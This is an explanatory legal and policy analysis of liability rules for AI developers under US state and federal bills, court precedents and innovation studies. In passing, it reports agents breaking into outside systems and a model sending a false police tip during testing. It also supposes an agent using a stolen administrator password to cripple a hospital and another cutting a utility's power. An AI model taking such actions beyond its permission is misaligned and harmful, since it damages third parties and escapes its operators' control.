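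Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would have made developers of advanced models strictly liable to people who were not using the model, if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. Developers would not have been liable if the user had intended the harm or could have foreseen it. The bill had no catastrophe threshold. It did not pass, but its test suits agents better than the ARCH Act's. A court can judge a break-in by an agent by asking how the law would treat an employee who did the same thing, without deciding whether AI in general is dangerous in the way dynamite is. However, courts would have to apply ideas such as intent to software.

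### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

In the months before these proposals, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside companies' systems and government websites. The Trump administration wants to rely on existing law, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show how careful a developer has to be.

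One weakness of hacking laws is that they are written for human criminals. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators in September that having to prove intent could limit the laws' use against AI companies, Roll Call reported. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to amend the hacking law. It would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards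 in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

The developer standard looks like negligence, although Hawley had described the plan as covering "reckless" design, which is harder to prove. "Should have known" is a low standard for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which already lets victims sue hackers but rules out claims for negligent software design. Unless the bill removes that exclusion, its developer standard may help prosecutors more than it helps a company that an agent has hacked.

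Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act is a discussion draft that would help third parties sue developers for harm by AI agents. Its name is short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to Targeted News Service. Third parties have a strong case for this help because they never chose the product or agreed to its terms. How much the draft would help them depends on whether they would still have to prove carelessness.

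The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, has one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That focus is close to Rhode Island's, since a user who orders an attack intends it. The liability rule is part of a larger plan that would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. In September, senators had been considering a proposal closer to SB 1047, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This might prevent disasters, but it would not provide compensation to anyone harmed.

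### An agent shuts down a hospital

Suppose a medical supplier asks an agent to find out why a hospital has not paid an invoice. The hospital's payment portal rejects the agent's login. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file online, uses it to log in, and changes settings that disable the hospital's records and scheduling for two weeks. Nobody is hurt, but repairs and canceled operations cost the hospital $40 million. The supplier did not want this to happen, and the hospital has no contract with the company that built the agent.

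**Under negligence law**, the hospital has to show what the developer should have done differently. Earlier break-ins by agents would help it prove that the danger was foreseeable, and the lack of a safeguard against using other people's passwords would help it prove carelessness. In California, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the agent acted on its own. The developer could still argue that its testing matched the rest of the industry's and that the hospital should have changed the password. Much of the loss may be unrecoverable because courts are as wary of compensating purely financial losses in negligence suits between strangers as they are in product cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighborhood but suffered no injury or property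 damage.

SB 1047 would have given the hospital no claim of its own, so it would have needed a negligence suit to recover its losses unless the attorney general won damages on its behalf. The loss is far below $500 million, but the developer could still have breached the bill, because its duty was to avoid an unreasonable *risk* of critical harm, and an agent that breaks into one hospital might well break into a hundred. The developer would probably have had to report the incident within 72 hours. If the attorney general proved that a breach had caused property damage, and the model's training had used $200 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million.

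Strict liability helps the hospital only if the statute covers its kind of loss. Rhode Island's bill fits well because the hospital was not a user, the supplier did not intend the break-in, and a human clerk who did the same thing would have committed a crime. Under the ARCH Act, the same developer's models would have to cause more than 25 incidents of this size in a year to pass the $1 billion threshold, even if all the losses counted as property damage. The hospital would have a better chance under the clause on critical infrastructure. A court might apply it to a region's only trauma center, but probably not to one of several hospitals in a large city.

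### Losses too large to pay

A liability rule cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected loss is $1 billion. If the developer could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the danger. Insurance may not cover the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes harms that no insurer can absorb, which is reason both to worry about frontier AI and to doubt that liability alone will control it.

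Weil concedes in a commentary for LawAI that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes requiring liability insurance and awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. For example, a hospital shut down by an AI failure could collect punitive damages because the same failure might have shut down every hospital in the country.

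This clever idea would require very large damages. If warning incidents like the hospital's have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, courts would have to award about $95 billion in extra damages for each one to make up the missing $950 million of deterrence. That is more than 2,000 times the hospital's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Smaller awards would still encourage developers to take more care, but they would not make up all the missing deterrence.

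### Users and open models

Schneier instead argues, in a passage quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as it treats a company's human staff. On that view, the supplier pays for the hospital's losses. This is sensible when the deployer chose the task and could have supervised it, but less convincing when the deployer gave a harmless instruction and only the developer could have trained the agent to stop at a locked door. A small supplier may also be unable to pay $40 million.

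Developers have a stronger complaint about deliberate misuse. Rhode Island's bill excused them when the user intended the harm, but the ARCH Act contains no such exception. If terrorists used a model to build a weapon that killed 100 people, the developer would owe the full damages no matter how good its safeguards were. The institute reasons that the developer profits from the activity and is in the best position to reduce the risk. That reasoning holds as long as the developer runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut people off.

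This argument is weaker for open models, because a developer cannot recall published weights or fix every copy. The ARCH Act would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any version for five years after release. Supporters can reply that this loss of control makes publication riskier, and that only companies able to afford a frontier training run would have to pay. But the bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm, with no time limit or foreseeability test. The bill doesn't exempt open models from this rule, so the five-year limit might not protect anyone.

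Liability may also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. 葉 reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, got the Chinese open model Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An American court could order its maker, Moonshot AI, to pay for a catastrophe but might have no way to collect. A strict rule could therefore discourage American companies from publishing their models while leaving Chinese ones available to the same users.

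## Limiting lawsuits: shields, safe harbors and preemption

Some lawmakers worry more that lawsuits will keep useful products off the market than that victims will go uncompensated. They have proposed liability shields and preemption of state AI rules, though preemption may not affect ordinary lawsuits.

### The case for limits

If a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each year, its developer could face 100 lawsuits a year. Juries in different counties may disagree about whether the same warning was adequate, so the company cannot know in advance what the law requires. A large company can pay lawyers to manage that risk, but legal fees can bankrupt a ten-person startup even if it wins. State legislatures add to the uncertainty by passing different rules. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues in his draft federal statute, the *Artificial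 Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), that this patchwork burdens startups and open-source developers most.

Supporters of limits also think responsibility should fall on whoever knows the situation. A doctor who asks a model about a drug dose knows the patient's allergies, and the developer does not. According to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*, they also argue that making developers responsible for every use of their tools could drive AI development to countries with weaker rules. Americans would then use AI built with even less oversight. Many supporters have China in mind when they make this argument.

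These arguments support different laws. Conflicting state rules are a reason for a single national standard, which could be a strict one. The cost to startups is a reason to exempt startups. The doctor example justifies protecting a developer only when someone else could have caught the mistake. The argument about China is the weakest, because a Chinese company whose app injures someone in Ohio faces the same Ohio law as an American company, although the victim may struggle to collect damages.

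### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would create a safe harbor, meaning a shield that a company earns by meeting conditions. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their AI systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients.

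To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known failures and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. It could omit trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection. The bill would not affect *Raine* or *Garcia*, because the teenagers in those cases used the chatbots directly rather than through a professional.

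Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool that misses a tumor. If the developer had disclosed that the tool often misses small tumors, the radiologist should have looked again, and it is reasonable for the patient to sue the radiologist. But if the tool failed in a way that neither the developer nor any competent radiologist could have spotted, the patient gets no compensation, because the radiologist was not careless and the developer has a shield.

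Drug law makes a similar distinction but gives companies less protection. In most states a drug company can satisfy its duty to warn by warning doctors instead of patients, but patients can still sue if the drug itself is defective. Under the RISE Act, disclosure would also protect against claims over defects. Like S. 2937, the bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

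### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have shielded developers of frontier models from liability for disasters, which the bill calls "critical harms", unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and to follow the protocol before release.

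Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Suppose a developer carelessly skips a routine test that its protocol never mentioned, and its AI agent, working unsupervised, breaks into a utility's control system and cuts off the power during a heat wave. If 60 people die and no one else is seriously injured, their families can sue for negligence, and at $5 million per death the developer would owe $300 million. If 150 people die, the developer would owe nothing because none of the families could sue.

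The threshold would also have distorted the trial. Serious injuries counted toward the 100, so a developer facing 60 death claims would have benefited from proving that the blackout had seriously injured 40 other people, while the families' lawyers would have wanted to show that those injuries were minor. The bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer might have tried to combine several incidents to reach 100.

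The protection also depended on whether a human was directing the model. If a criminal had guided the agent through the attack step by step, the shield would not have applied. Except where weapons were involved, the bill therefore protected the developer when its system went wrong by itself but not when someone else misused it, which is the opposite of what the argument about user responsibility would suggest.

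In return, the bill required little of developers. A protocol had to summarize the developer's tests, danger thresholds and precautions, but the bill set no standard for how safe a model had to be. The developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside evaluators, so it could say it would use none. It could skip the paperwork for a new model if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow European Union requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Lehane (2025) had raised the same idea with California's governor on behalf of OpenAI in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

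*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticized the exchange. Anat Lior of Drexel University noted that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Concern about small developers doesn't justify the bill either, because the bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing.

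### How the Illinois fight ended

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April. Until then, the company had mostly opposed bills that would have increased its liability, according to a *Wired* report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). In the same report, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinoisans opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group backed a rival bill and the poll question was one-sided, so the true figure may be lower, but a large majority probably opposed such an exemption.

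Anthropic publicly opposed the bill within days. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic favored SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection. Munis reports that the bill would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

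In May, OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published testimony to the Illinois Senate in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill because it moved toward a consistent national approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for support.

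This explanation is hard to accept. SB 3444 required developers to publish only if they wanted the shield, so without the shield there was almost nothing left to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, the reversal had practical consequences, because OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed SB 315, a successor to SB 3261 that requires outside audits.

The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 went to a panel on AI and social media in February, and its supporters pursued the proposal through SB 315 instead. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that both chambers passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state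 to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Victims get no new right to sue (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). They must rely on ordinary tort law, although a damning audit report would be useful evidence if they could obtain it.

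### Overriding state rules without blocking lawsuits

Ball's draft would override some state rules without protecting developers from ordinary lawsuits. For three years, states could not impose new duties on how developers train, test or release models in the areas of algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. But the draft describes tort law as better suited to fast-changing technology than fixed regulations, and it preserves laws of general applicability, which apply to everyone and not just AI companies. A state could not order developers to train their models to recognize suicidal users, for example, but the family of the 15-year-old in the companion-app example could still sue the developer for not having done that training.

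The wording of such a clause can affect whether lawsuits survive. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a heart catheter burst during surgery. A federal statute barred states from adding "requirements" for approved medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that a successful lawsuit would impose one. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued after a boat's propeller killed his wife. The statute in that case barred any conflicting state "law or regulation", and the Court let him sue because it held that this phrase did not cover ordinary tort claims. Ball's draft uses "law or regulation", so lawsuits would probably survive. If Congress wrote "requirements" instead, it could unintentionally block them.

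The policy framework the White House released on March 20, 2026 combined preemption with limits on developers' liability. According to The Fulcrum, it called for one national standard but would have let states enforce their own laws protecting children, consumers and public safety. It also asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. Depending on how Congress wrote it, a rule on misuse could end suits like the one over the Florida State University shooting.

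On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and required large developers to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft would not have blocked generally applicable laws or rules covering what happens after deployment. Ordinary negligence and product liability suits would therefore have continued. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act could have been blocked, because it applies only to AI and declares frontier *development* abnormally dangerous.

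Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state AI laws into a ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but concluded that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad.

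The sponsors narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that version blocked only new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It probably would not have blocked the ARCH Act. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reported in December that the new version would not override stronger state laws.

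The July version did shield auditors. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) made federally licensed auditors immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception was for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Without some protection, few firms might agree to audit a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But an auditor paid by the developer could carelessly miss an obvious danger and owe the victims nothing. A cap on damages would protect auditors from ruin and still give them a reason to be careful.

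According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the September Senate proposal for a federal duty of care on developers would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks and had not published a text. Victims would be worse off than they are now if the bill displaced state negligence law and only the government could enforce the federal duty. If the bill displaced only state AI regulations, victims could keep their existing claims and might use a breach of the federal duty as evidence.

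### The administration turns to lawsuits

By autumn, the White House was describing lawsuits as a way to make AI safe. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing, the administration's AI task force told companies to report such incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It did not specify the penalty for failing to do so, according to Eastland.

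Bessent's position is compatible with the March framework if developers are liable for what their systems do on their own but not for what criminals do with them. Many cases will fall between these two, with a user giving an agent a harmless instruction and the agent carrying it out in a harmful way. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do is still unsettled.

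The intent requirement in hacking law is part of a wider gap. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The false police tip is an example. A person who knowingly files a false report commits a crime, but Anthropic did not know about the tip in advance, and prosecutors cannot charge a model because it is not a person. Someone hurt in a resulting police raid could sue only for negligence and would face the usual difficulty of proving it.

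Only courts and legislatures can change the rules, so the administration cannot close this gap by endorsing liability. Trahan's CLAIM Act would go furthest toward closing the gap because, Stanciuc reports, it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

### Does liability slow innovation?

The best evidence comes from other industries. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance to measure each one's legal risk. At the average level of risk, liability was associated with about 15 percent higher research spending relative to sales. A plausible reason is that companies spent money designing safer products. At very high levels, more liability was associated with less innovation.

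*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) describes a case of that reversal. Around 1990, jaw implants containing Teflon began to fail, and their manufacturer went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, which had sold the manufacturer a few cents' worth of Teflon per implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent far more on its defense than it had ever earned from implants, and it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that after the suits, implant patents fell by about 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had only provided raw materials that met the agreed specifications.

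A company that sells a general-purpose model is in some ways like DuPont. If hospitals bring in 1 percent of its revenue and most of its legal risk, it may stop selling to them, which would hurt medical startups that rely on its model. This is a good argument for something like the RISE Act but a poor one for SB 3444, because an agent that attacks a power grid causes the harm itself, while DuPont supplied a harmless raw material that someone else built into a bad product.

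An earlier study by Galasso and Luo, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), found that inventors patented fewer medical devices when states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. This complicates the argument for shields, since legal risk can create demand for safer technology. The RISE Act would preserve some of that demand by leaving professionals liable.

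None of these studies can show how much liability would slow AI. They cover physical products, which change slowly and whose risks insurers know how to price. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI, because companies keep many of their methods secret, and a fall in patents does not show whether the lost inventions would have helped or hurt people. But the studies cast doubt on the claim that any increase in liability reduces innovation. The effect depends on the amount of liability and on whether it falls on a company that can make the product safer.

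### The incentive to prevent disasters

Critics reply that shields remove the incentive for care where carelessness would do the most damage. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a safeguard that would cut the yearly chance of a $3 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard would prevent $15 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that would have to pay for the disaster has a financial reason to buy it. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe victims nothing, whether or not it bought the safeguard, unless a court found it reckless. It might still buy the safeguard to protect its reputation or because its managers don't want to hurt anyone, but the law would have removed one of the main reasons to buy it.

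SB 3444 set its threshold at $1 billion, so it would have protected companies like Anthropic from a wide range of losses that they could afford to pay. In May, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. Defenders of a shield can argue that liability deters catastrophes poorly because no company can pay for the worst of them, but that applies to disasters costing trillions, not to losses near the bill's threshold.

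The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that holding developers liable for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, would give their other safety duties consequences. It acknowledges that turning this principle into a workable legal standard is the hard part.

Congress has limited liability for catastrophes before while still providing compensation for victims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, but it requires reactor operators to carry insurance and, since 1975, to contribute to a shared pool if the damage exceeds their coverage. SB 3444 would have taken away victims' claims without providing any insurance or fund to replace them.
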